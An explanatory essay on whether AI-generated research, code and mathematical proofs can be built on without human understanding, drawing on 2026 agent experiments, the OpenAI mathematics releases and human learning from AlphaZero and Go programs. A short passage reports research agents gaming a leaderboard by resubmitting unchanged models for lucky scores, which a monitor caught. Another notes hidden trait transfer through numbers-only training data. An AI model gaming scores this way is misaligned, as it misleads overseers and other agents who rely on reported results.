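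Chen and colleagues also tested which parts of the system mattered by removing them. In the runs on sycophancy, the agents closed 23.3 per cent of the gap to a perfect score with the forum and 17.1 per cent without it. In a separate comparison, removing a survey of the existing literature lowered the figure from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent. The direction agrees with Schmidgall and Moor's result, but the evidence is weak. Each figure comes from a single run, and the two starting figures, 23.3 and 29.4, differ by about as much as the forum's apparent effect.

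The agents tended to converge on one method. Of their proposals for reducing sycophancy, 98 per cent used the same basic approach, taken from a well-known paper by humans. This resembles the monoculture that Messeri and Crockett fear, although for two other behaviours the agents switched methods when another worked better.

A monitoring system detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. Without the monitoring, a lucky score near the top of the leaderboard could lead other agents to build on a method that was no better than the rest.

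The agents' results did not improve when they started from a human researcher's idea. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) argues that people and AI working together will improve AI faster than AI alone. The result gives little support to that claim, but it is a poor test of it, because Weston and Foerster mean continuing collaboration, from choosing the problem to analysing the errors, rather than a single idea at the start.

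### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 for model use, plus separate computing power for experiments.

The agents did all of the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the weaknesses reappeared.

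One agent looked for a way to detect when a model is given data unlike its training data. It tested six signals from inside the model, found that none of them gave an advantage, and concluded that looking inside the model does not help. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called that conclusion "a huge leap". The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction.

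In an archive, an unjustified negative conclusion could do more harm than an obviously bad paper. Agents who believed that the model contained nothing useful would not look inside it, so they would never discover the mistake. More readers would not help if they all made the same mistake, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that automated research on tasks that are hard to judge may contain systematic errors that both humans and agents miss.

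Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues tested single projects, not a community that had time to correct itself, and they plan to repeat the experiment with newer models. Their results still suggest that the successes on scored problems do not yet carry over to research in which the agent must decide what counts as an answer.

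### Software that rests on machine-written code

Software is the largest existing case of machine-produced work that depends on other machine-produced work. Almost every program depends on code that its author has not read, and AI systems write a growing share of that code.

In July 2026 He and colleagues reported on 802 developers whose output doubled with AI while their revert rate, the share of changes later undone, stayed flat. Developers often undo a change because it has broken something, so the flat rate suggests that the additional code was no more likely than earlier code to cause problems that somebody noticed. It doesn't show whether the code was easy to extend, and it wouldn't include faults that appear years later.

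According to an MIT Sloan account from September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match. At those figures, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before.

This could be a sign of a stall, if machine-written code is so hard to build on that developers need more and more of it to finish anything. But human review and testing may also have become the bottleneck, AI may divide the same work into more pieces, or users may not need many more programs. Neither result shows whether unread code makes the next piece of work harder.

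In a more direct test, AI systems would add the same hundred features to two copies of a program, but people would read and reorganise the code in only one copy. If features took longer and longer to add to the unread copy, that would be evidence of a stall.

### Whether AI research feeds back on itself

When AI systems do AI research, their results might also improve the researchers. Cunningham and colleagues took up this possibility in September 2026, and the research equation gives a simple way of stating it. Let A be the quality of AI software, and suppose that the amount of research effort, L, rises in proportion to A because better software gets more research out of the same computers. The equation then becomes

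dA/dt = constant · A^(λ + φ)

The percentage growth of A speeds up if λ + φ is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 0.75 for λ. At that value, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 19 per cent if φ is 0.5 and lowers it by about 16 per cent if φ is 0. Growth accelerates only if φ is above 0.25, which means that research has to benefit a good deal from earlier results. If agents could not make good use of one another's findings when no human had read them, φ would be lower. Nobody knows its value for research without human readers, and the formula also ignores any shortage of computers for running experiments.

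In a small practical example, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, raised the early version's score on a test of behaviour to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. This improved Opus 4.8's behaviour but not its research ability, so it did not complete the loop in which AI systems make each other better at research.

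Kirgis and colleagues mention another example, which is harder to assess. In July 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved the company's researchers several weeks. OpenAI's 81-page document about the models does not mention this contribution.

### Accurate orbits without gravity

For machine knowledge to accumulate, it must also be useful outside the task that produced it. Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested this in 2025 with the model that predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly. They trained it on a few examples of a related task, predicting the strength of the force on a planet. This should have been easy for a model whose internal representation was organised around Newton's law of gravitation.

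The model's answers were far from the true forces. The researchers searched for a formula that matched those answers and got meaningless expressions that differed between groups of solar systems. The model seemed to rely on many local rules that predicted orbits but had little to do with force. Another machine could use the model to predict orbits, but it could not extract a law that the model did not contain.

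Other results suggest that the failure depends on how people design and train the model. In 2022 Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law from 30 years of solar system data, although they had built some of Newton's mechanics into their network. In 2026 Ziming Liu and colleagues returned to Vafa's problem with a more general network. It learned to fit ellipses, much as Kepler did, when it could use a long history of positions, but developed an internal representation of forces when they restricted it to the most recent ones. Such networks can therefore learn something like the law, but Liu and colleagues already knew the right answer, which made it easier to choose a helpful restriction.

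Research agents can also pass on what they find by writing programs, formulas and explanations. Any agent that downloaded KawaiiCorgi's arrangement could see the whole numbers in it, whatever the agent's own internal workings. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, each agent had to explain its method in a short paper before testing it, and a monitor rejected papers that did not match the code. A written explanation can still be wrong or shallow, but later agents can test it, which they cannot do with rules hidden inside a network.

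### Learning from machine output

AI systems may also learn from one another through training, but early results were discouraging. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models can degrade when each is trained on text produced by the one before, an effect they called model collapse. They trained the first model on human text, and by the ninth generation a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

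When AI models learn from one another's texts, rare topics disappear first. Suppose 1 per cent of texts mention a certain disease, and each model learns only from 100 texts by the previous one. The chance that none of the 100 mentions the disease is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. If that happens, no later model in the line can learn about it.

Shumailov trained later models on little or none of the original text. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in the same year that keeping the original text largely prevents the collapse. In a simple statistical model, they compared replacing the data in each generation with adding the new data to the old. With replacement, the error after ten generations is ten times the original. With accumulation, the error grows more slowly because each new batch is a smaller share of the total. After ten generations it is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/100, or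 about 1.55 times the original, and it never exceeds 1.65 times in any later generation.

AI systems can even improve using only their own output if there is an external test of what is good. AlphaGo Zero did this by making millions of small discoveries that built on one another, according to David Silver, whom Dharna and colleagues quote. The rules of Go determined who won each game, so bad ideas led to losses. Proof checkers and physical measurements can provide such a test in some sciences, but the two papers that Kirgis and colleagues studied had none.

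Selecting good output does not remove every risk. Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model with a preference for cats can pass it to another model through training data made up only of numbers. A person reading the numbers would see nothing unusual. Du and Chung had their agents investigate this effect. The agents found a way to restore the transfer when it failed, and they also found a pattern that human researchers had reported independently.

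An archive of papers resembles the safer kind of training as long as it keeps the human literature and the original measurements. But agents read only what a search returns. If machine papers outnumbered human ones by a hundred to one, the human papers might rarely appear in the results, even though nobody had deleted them. Schmidgall and Moor avoided this by having the agents in their laboratory read five papers from the ordinary literature each time, however many papers the agents had written.

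## The test case of mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians can build on a theorem without waiting for laboratory experiments, and by mid-2026 a machine could check a proof within hours or days. If research can build on results that no human has read, we should see it early in mathematics. Between May and October, OpenAI's systems announced solutions to a series of famous problems. For each one, we can ask who built on the result, how soon, and whether they had to understand it first.

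### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs. In a large grid of points with whole-number coordinates, a point far from the edges has 12 others at a distance of exactly 5, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid by a factor of five turns these distances into 1. With larger grids and better-chosen distances, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε above 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

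OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its models had disproved Erdős's conjecture. The points of a grid correspond to numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with number systems of increasing degree, in which each number has more independent coordinates, and then projected the points onto the plane. Mathematicians had already used such systems to pack spheres and design codes. But most experts believed the conjecture, so few had seriously looked for a counterexample.

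OpenAI had sent the proof to outside mathematicians before the announcement. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), written by nine of them, gives a shorter and more general version. The model's argument had controlled how several prime numbers behave in its number systems, but Will Sawin, one of the nine, noticed after reading it that one prime is enough. The exponent in their simplified proof exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) reports that by 27 May Sawin had found a construction with an exponent of 1.014114. The best upper bound on the exponent is still 4/3, set in 1984.

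Other people also worked on the problem. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) cites an online discussion of the best exponent that began on 21 May, and computed certificates from the following weeks. Senger published his unfinished work on the upper limit, most of it from 2015 to 2021, because the problem had become popular again.

### A second conjecture within about a week

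The most important follow-up concerned sums and products. If a number can be paired with itself, pairs from the set {1, 2, 3, 4} give 7 different sums and 9 different products. Pairs from {1, 2, 4, 8} give 10 sums but only 7 products. Erdős conjectured that a large set cannot have few of both, and that for a set of n numbers the larger of the two counts must be close to n².

Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, constructed sets for which both counts stay below n^(2−c), where c is a fixed positive number. (This is the mathematician Thomas Bloom, not Nicholas Bloom, the economist who measured research productivity.) Their rough calculation makes c at least 0.00000087. For a set of 10¹⁰⁰ numbers, that puts the limit about 0.02 per cent below n². The result matters because it disproves the conjecture and because of how they found the sets.

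An older construction multiplied a short run of powers, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, by a run of consecutive whole numbers. The powers give few products, but they spread out so quickly that there are too many sums. In a number system of high degree, far more numbers behave like powers of 2 under multiplication without spreading out so fast, so the numbers of sums and products can both stay small. The four mathematicians write that the unit distance counterexample inspired them to revisit number systems of high degree. They needed much less number theory than the OpenAI model had used. They used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board, and it suggested one short lemma, but almost everything else came from people.

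They reused the idea of where to look for counterexamples and a new reason to doubt an old conjecture, but not most of the original proof. They also understood that proof well, since Thomas Bloom and Sawin had both helped to simplify it. The period of about a week is counted from OpenAI's announcement, so it excludes the time they had already spent reading.

They point out that, despite their result, the conjecture may still be true in number systems of bounded degree, including the ordinary whole numbers. In October, *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* (2026) examined constructions within a single number system.

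### How machines found the same proof

AI systems also disproved the sum-product conjecture after the human paper appeared. *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over R with GPT-5.5 Pro* (Huang, 2026) compares the proofs and adds an experiment. Huang gave GPT-5.5 Pro the statement of the theorem, told it that mathematicians had accepted a proof, and asked it to find one without web access. The model version he used dates from 23 April, before both the human and machine breakthroughs in May.

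| Who or what found a proof | Starting point | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | The unit distance proof, which two of them had helped to simplify | The first proof |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, prompted by Boris Alexeev | The unit distance proof and an instruction to use the same approach | A proof |
| An agent using Claude Mythos | Levent Alpöge calls the work autonomous, but the agent is not public | A proof |
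| Huang's agent | The statement, and an assurance that it was true | Correct proofs in 7 of 8 trials |

Two of the seven proofs use a different approach from the human proof and need less number theory. In the failed trial, the agent identified the gap in its argument. Huang checked the proofs himself, using AI to help him understand them.

GPT-5.5 Pro could therefore reach the second result without having seen the first. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a similar case, in which agents using Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on the unit distance problem offline for 15 rounds, carrying partial results and failed attempts from one round to the next. The agents produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's proof.

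But Huang gave his agent valuable information when he told it that the conjecture was false. In the remarks on the unit distance proof, the mathematician Timothy Gowers measures a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. His first hint for the unit distance problem is to look for a counterexample. That hint could be a single bit of information, but it would have surprised almost everyone, including Gowers, who had never thought of looking for one. Huang suggests that agents could attempt both a proof and a disproof, which would take about twice as much computation. Somebody would still have to choose the problem, and Huang chose one that people had just solved.

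### A correct proof that taught people little

The next result was much harder to read. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is, roughly, whether a smooth three-dimensional flow that obeys them always stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, announced a proof that it need not. A fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth force, can develop a vortex whose speed grows without limit in a finite time. Whether this can happen without an outside force remains open.

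The proof is an example of machines building on a machine result. Nearly 100 of OpenAI's agents first worked for about 50 hours to solve a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The staff also used an AI system to collect the most useful findings from different groups of agents and pass them on. The agents reached a solution about 88 hours after the whole effort began, so they had the Euler result for at most a day and a half. OpenAI does not mention any mathematician studying the Euler proof during that time.

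The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages. Reading them at ten seconds each would take a person 7,500 hours, or almost four working years. People still chose the problems, assigned agents to both possible answers, and judged after the Euler result that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. Human mathematicians had also spent years finding flows that might break down, and Quanta Magazine describes one such result from 2013 on the Euler equations.

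The 166-page paper was of little immediate use outside OpenAI. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, James Maynard says it has been very difficult to extract any understanding from the paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano complains that it doesn't separate the important parts from the routine ones, but he thinks the proof could help the field after serious rewriting. Mathematicians accepted the result mainly because Lean had verified the formal version, which took another 17 hours to produce.

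### Papers that cite the September proofs

Despite these complaints, other papers soon cited the proofs. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) came out in the same month, and its reference list cites two sections and three appendices of OpenAI's manuscript. *Part II* (2026) followed in November. In October, *Finite-time blowup of the Euler equation without forcing* (2026) cited OpenAI's Euler proof almost section by section.

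Someone had evidently found the relevant parts of these proofs within weeks. *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026), an October paper about fluids in porous material such as sand, refers to the Euler manuscript together with an "exposition" of it, so people had begun explaining at least the Euler result within two months.

Another September paper shows how little a later argument may need to know. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (2026) inserts one flow that breaks down, which it treats as a finished building block, into other flows. The steps are roughly these:

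1. Take any smooth flow up to a time T.
2. Shortly before T, change it slightly so that the fluid is at rest in a small region.
3. Put the building block into that region, where it breaks down at time T.
4. Adjust the outside force to account for both changes.

The altered flow is zero wherever the building block is active, so the terms for their interaction vanish. To insert the block, one has to know its size, when it starts and that it breaks down, but not why it breaks down. This is a very clear case of black-box use, whichever proof supplies the block.

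Other researchers used the announcement only to see which questions were still open. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) sets out one possible route to the case without an outside force. Lean has checked its theorems, but they concern sequences and functions of real numbers and have not yet been connected to actual fluid flows.

These papers are recent preprints, so it is too early to say how many will last. A citation doesn't show how well an author understood the source, or whether an AI system found the relevant section. The papers make it hard to claim that an unreadable proof stops all further work, but they cannot show that anyone made progress without working through the proof.

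### Two versions of one theorem

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the Navier–Stokes paper with the Lean code and found that the two differ, so people who built on the paper had another reason to read carefully.

In one simple example, a user gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of a true statement, that the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial is 1. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors. Lean accepted the resulting formal proof, which was correct even though the user's proof was wrong.

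In the Navier–Stokes paper, Lemma 8.6 bounds the solution of an auxiliary equation. To control m derivatives of the solution, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the Lean code uses m + 5. The formal version is weaker because it needs one more derivative. The proofs also differ. In another passage, about pressure, the Lean bound contains an extra quantity and is hard to compare with the paper's.

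Bastounis and colleagues do not say the paper is wrong. According to *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026), Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs.

This matters mainly to someone who wants to reuse a step of the proof, rather than only the main theorem. Suppose a researcher working on a related equation can control only m + 4 derivatives of the input. The lemma in the paper would apply, but Lean has not checked it in that form. A machine that imported the Lean code would use a different lemma. People and machines could then build on different proofs of the same theorem, and an idea that worked in one might fail in the other.

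### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October OpenAI released far more results than anyone could absorb quickly. The blogger thezvi (2026) reports 722 manuscripts with solutions to 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the model had tried. Each solution took an average of three hours of computing. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts, which had no Lean proofs, leaving 719.

Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age (2026) that OpenAI also amended several papers whose mistakes had invalidated their results. The company said it had formalised 300 of the main results. If each settles a different problem, the share of problems with a formalised main result is about 81 per cent. But if the code fails to state the main theorem in about 38 of every 290 cases, as in Kevin Buzzard's count, the share with a formal proof of what the paper claims is about 70 per cent.

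Lee also describes a colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. The colleague tried to read the paper and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. He now knew the answer to his question but could not use the method.

### Theorems that were waiting for an answer

Some of the October results had immediate uses. Mathematicians often prove that a statement is true if a certain conjecture is true. A proof of the conjecture, from any source, then establishes the statement as well.

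One result concerned the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about where a certain function connected with prime numbers can be zero. OpenAI's model proved a weaker version that rules out zeros in a whole strip. Thezvi notes that this is enough for some purposes, such as quickly finding square roots in arithmetic modulo a prime without random guessing. Alpöge later published his proof of the full hypothesis, which established many more theorems that had assumed it. For example, Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that, if the hypothesis is true, a standard formula for the number of primes below x is off by less than √x · log x / (8π) for x of 2,657 or more. At x = 10⁴⁰, that is an error of less than one part in 10¹⁷, and people can use this bound without understanding the new proof.

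The release also included a claimed proof of Subhash Khot's unique games conjecture, which is about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Suppose someone wants to split a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A 1995 method always achieves at least 87.8 per cent of the maximum number of links between the groups. Khot and three co-authors showed that no efficient method can guarantee more if the conjecture is true and P differs from NP. If OpenAI's proof holds, researchers can stop looking for a better guarantee, provided that P differs from NP, as most of them believe.

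These are real cases of building on results that almost nobody has understood. They happened so quickly because people who had long studied the conjecture had already proved what would follow if it were true, sometimes decades earlier. The supply of these conditional theorems is limited. Once a new proof has made them unconditional, further progress requires new theorems, which a person or machine has to think of.

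### A disproof and a secret proof

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. One extends the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space a needle needs to turn in every direction, from three dimensions to any number of dimensions. Another disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is roughly the claim that the time needed to solve a certain kind of logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI published the AI's output for these two.

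The second result has almost the opposite effect of the proofs about prime numbers. Computer scientists had shown that many other problems have no fast solution if the hypothesis is true. Those arguments are still valid, but because the hypothesis is false, they no longer show that the problems are hard, though they may be hard for other reasons. Knowing only that the hypothesis is false doesn't tell researchers which of these problems have fast solutions. To find out, they will have to examine how the new method solves the logic puzzles and whether it works on other problems.

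OpenAI has not released the third proof, which is 1,147 pages long. The company says the proof shows that Yang–Mills theory, a foundation of particle physics, exists as a consistent mathematical object. A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before publishing it. Hindustan Times reports that mathematicians at a London meeting on 29 October criticised this kind of secrecy, which they think makes errors more likely.

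News of a result can change what others try, even if the proof is hidden and no outsider can build on its steps. OpenAI started its own work on the Millennium problems after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of them, and Huang's agent succeeded after being told little more than that a proof existed. The effect is probably smaller for Yang–Mills, because most physicists already assumed that the theory was sound.

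### Whether an answer can close a line of inquiry

Many mathematicians worry less about whether such results are correct than about how they will affect the field. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published on 2 June 2026 and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, holds that a proof should show why a statement is true, and that mathematicians need expert knowledge both to use mathematics and to find new questions. Its signatories fear that researchers will choose problems because machines can handle them, and that some understanding of the field may disappear permanently. One of their recommendations is that mathematical organisations consider requiring human descriptions of the central arguments in machine proofs.

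After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields Medalists published a statement criticising the "misaligned goals" of AI companies and mathematicians. Maynard, who signed it, told NPR that the point of the problem had been the human understanding behind the answer. Tristan Buckmaster, who was working with Alpöge on closely related problems, had hoped that deeper insight into the equations would give new tools for studying turbulence.

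This suggests an argument for a stall. A famous open problem gives people a reason to invent new methods. Larry Guth and Nets Katz, for example, solved a problem of Erdős closely related to unit distances and introduced tools that led to solutions of many others. If a machine settles a problem without a comparable idea, people lose that reason and get no new tools. Thomas Bloom's comments on the unit distance result partly support this argument. He writes that some people may be disappointed by how little it reveals, because proving the conjecture would probably have required new geometric methods. Scientific American reports that several of the experts OpenAI consulted also compared the counterexample unfavourably with a proof.

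The events that followed count against the strongest version of the argument, because they suggest that an answer can create several new reasons to study a subject even as it removes one. The counterexample brought no new geometric tools, but it helped overturn a second conjecture within about a week, and people are still trying to find the true exponent between 1.014 and 4/3. The Navier–Stokes proof leaves open the case without an outside force, and at least one paper proposes a way to attack it.

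According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, Gowers fears that fewer people will spend years becoming experts, so the literature could grow enormously within a decade or two without any human community understanding it. He broadly supports the Leiden Declaration but has not signed it. In a piece titled *The Leiden Declaration*, profbachman objects that the declaration's recommendations protect the culture of mathematics more than its values.

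The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, asked AI companies to stop testing proprietary models on advanced mathematical problems. OpenAI said it had consulted the group and drawn on its recommendations when deciding how to release the October results. But those results came from testing an unreleased model on thousands of such problems. The group left it to mathematicians to judge how far OpenAI had followed its advice.

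Other mathematicians expect faster progress. Abhishek Saha, a number theorist in London, says he used GPT-5.5 Pro to do routine work in one day that would previously have taken weeks. Trefor Bazett thinks people and AI together could bring about a golden age. Alex Kontorovich says in Roberts, *'Breathtaking', 'devastating': Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*, that a person who had proved the weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis would have won an instant Fields Medal. Thomas Bloom, despite his reservations, expects number theorists to look closely at other open problems in geometry.

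Their optimism fits what happened in May, when experts could read the new proof and already knew most of the theory it used. Saha also supervised the work himself. Neither case shows how quickly people would advance if they had hundreds of papers they couldn't read.

### How much seven months can reveal

The people who built on these results learned mathematics before AI could do research. Jeannot expects a shortage of trained scientists only after some years of rising output, so high output in 2026 fits his prediction and the view that machines can continue alone equally well.

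There is also no comparison group. The sum-product paper appeared quickly, but some human breakthroughs also produce follow-up papers within days. To learn whether unread proofs are harder to build on, someone would have to compare them with human proofs of similar importance, wait at least a year, and count the later results that used each one. The famous cases are also a biased sample, because they attract many more readers than an ordinary lemma.

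The 4,000 problems in OpenAI's October effort were existing open questions. Solving them shows that machines can answer questions that people considered worth asking. It also leaves fewer such questions to solve, which is the simplest form of the fishing-out effect. Thezvi comments that nobody can yet show that AI is better than people at making conjectures, although he expects that to change soon. Until it does, progress will increasingly depend on how fast people can come up with good new conjectures.

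A stronger test would follow a long chain in which no human explained any of the intermediate results and machines also chose the next questions. The work from unit distances to sums and products was a short chain, and experts read the first result. The step from Euler to Navier–Stokes comes closer, since agents used a new machine result within hours and Lean verified the final theorem. But a human committee chose the Navier–Stokes problem in 2000, and OpenAI's staff decided when the agents would start on it.

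## Whether human understanding can keep up

In the early 1970s William Thurston proved theorems faster than other mathematicians could absorb them. He worked on foliations, which fill a space with layers, much as pages fill a book. In his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, he recalls that he found the exact condition for a space to have a foliation, proved several other major results, and built up a backlog he had no time to write up. Within a couple of years people began leaving the field. Mathematicians told one another that Thurston was cleaning it out, graduate students stopped choosing the subject, and he soon moved on too.

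Thurston thought the field still had good questions, and that neighbouring subjects would have advanced much faster if people had stayed in it. He believed that by 1994 few mathematicians understood it anywhere near as well as specialists had two decades earlier, even though the theorems were still in the library.

Thurston gives two reasons. His papers relied on background he had picked up from colleagues and did not explain, so newcomers found the key proofs very hard to learn. He had also assumed that other mathematicians wanted answers, but they wanted to understand the subject themselves and earn credit for their own theorems.

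Thurston worked differently when he turned to three-dimensional spaces. He conjectured that every such space divides into pieces with standard geometries, and proved this for a large class of spaces. But he was slow to publish proofs and spent most of his time explaining how he thought. About 1,200 people received his notes, and seminar groups told him they had spent three weeks working out a single section. At a workshop in 1980, he could explain some steps to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture first. Other steps were easy to explain to analysts but took topologists much longer. This time the field grew, and others found new proofs of his theorem. Grigori Perelman proved the full conjecture in 2002 and 2003 by a different method, as Thurston had thought likely.

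Thurston could leave credit for others because he was already famous. An AI company that advertises the problems it has solved has a reason to keep the credit for itself. Thurston wrote that he had avoided two bad outcomes: keeping his discovery secret, and presenting a finished theory so hard to learn that nobody would keep it alive. OpenAI's unreleased Yang–Mills proof resembles the first, and mathematicians have complained of something like the second in the Navier–Stokes paper.

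Thurston's account is one man's recollection of his own career. *As Thurston Says* criticises educational researchers for drawing general conclusions from the remarks of famous mathematicians, with Thurston's essay as its main example. The loss was also partly reversible. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) notes that Thurston's 1976 paper had called for more work on foliations, especially by more visual methods than his own. About forty years later, Gaël Meigniez returned to Thurston's ideas and showed that a well-known theorem about foliations in three dimensions has no counterpart in higher dimensions.

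### An author who can answer questions

As a student, Thurston distrusted the way mathematicians cited results without proof. He then found that he could ask people, who would explain the proof or send him to somebody who could. He concluded that mathematical knowledge existed mainly in a community of people, and that documents only supported it. If nobody has read the proofs in an archive, there is no such community to explain them.

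A reader who gets stuck in a machine's proof can still question an AI system. The system can answer thousands of people at once, whereas Thurston never had enough time. But Thurston's answers drew on years of thinking about the subject, including his failures. An AI system without a record of how it found a proof has to work from the text, as any outsider would. With that record, it might recall the failed attempts better than a person could. Researchers can test whether people learn much by questioning such a system, and the best evidence so far comes from board games.

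### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract new ideas from the chess program and teach them to people. They worked roughly as follows:

1. They compared AlphaZero's preferred lines of play with inferior ones, and looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that separated the two. Each pattern was a candidate concept.
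2. They kept a concept only if a weaker version of the program could learn it from examples and then choose better moves in new positions.
3. They discarded concepts that human games already expressed well.
4. Four grandmasters attempted puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to others, and then attempted new ones.

All four improved, according to the 2023 preprint:

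| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 42% |
| Second | 33% | 58% |
| Third | 25% | 42% |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% |

Each player saw between 36 and 48 puzzles. If these were divided equally between the three phases, the four players together solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing the solutions and 24 of 52 after. A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move. The study had no comparison group that practised without seeing the solutions, so practice may explain some of the gain. There was also one concept that the players did not learn.

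The result shows that people can learn some of a superhuman system's knowledge, even when nobody knew beforehand what that knowledge was. It can't show how much they can learn, because the second step removed every concept that another network had failed to learn. The earlier study *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* gives some reason for optimism, because it found many human concepts in AlphaZero's network even though the program trained without any human games.

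### Professional Go after 2016

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman Go program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose clearly after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and strong programs became available in 2017.

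Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, a move that did this was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves on the researchers' scale of quality. Afterwards it was about 0.09 points worse.

The researchers found that players also improved in situations where memorising the program's moves would be little help, which suggests they had learned something general about the game. About 60 per cent of human moves differed from the program's choice, and these moves improved too. So did moves 21 to 50, although by move 21, 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before. Players also responded better when their opponents departed from the program's recommendations.

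Access to a Go program seems to have improved players' moves more than the news that one had beaten Lee. *Computers and chess masters* reviews studies in which the quality of moves stayed about the same until a free program appeared in early 2017, almost a year after Lee's defeat. Players in the Korean Army, who could not use such a program, did not improve significantly. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) similarly suggests that people improve when they can observe the program's reasoning. A professional with a program at home can try a different move and see how it replies, which is more like questioning Thurston than reading his papers.

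Younger Go players gained much more than older ones, but across all players the improvement levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years. People learned from the Go programs without catching up with them. Go is also a favourable case for human learning, because everything a player learns is about the same game, whereas understanding one machine-made theorem may not help a specialist understand the next.

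### Learning a skill with AI assistance

Go professionals must play matches without a program, so they have a strong reason to understand what programs show them. Researchers and programmers can usually consult AI while they work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how this affects learning. They asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete two short tasks with Trio, a code library that was new to them. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

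The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67 per cent, with the largest difference on questions about finding errors (InfoQ, 2026). The AI group was not significantly faster. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them on their own.

But the averages hide large differences in how people used the assistant:

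| How people used the assistant | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Left all the code to it | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began by themselves, then left more and more to it | 22 minutes | 35% |
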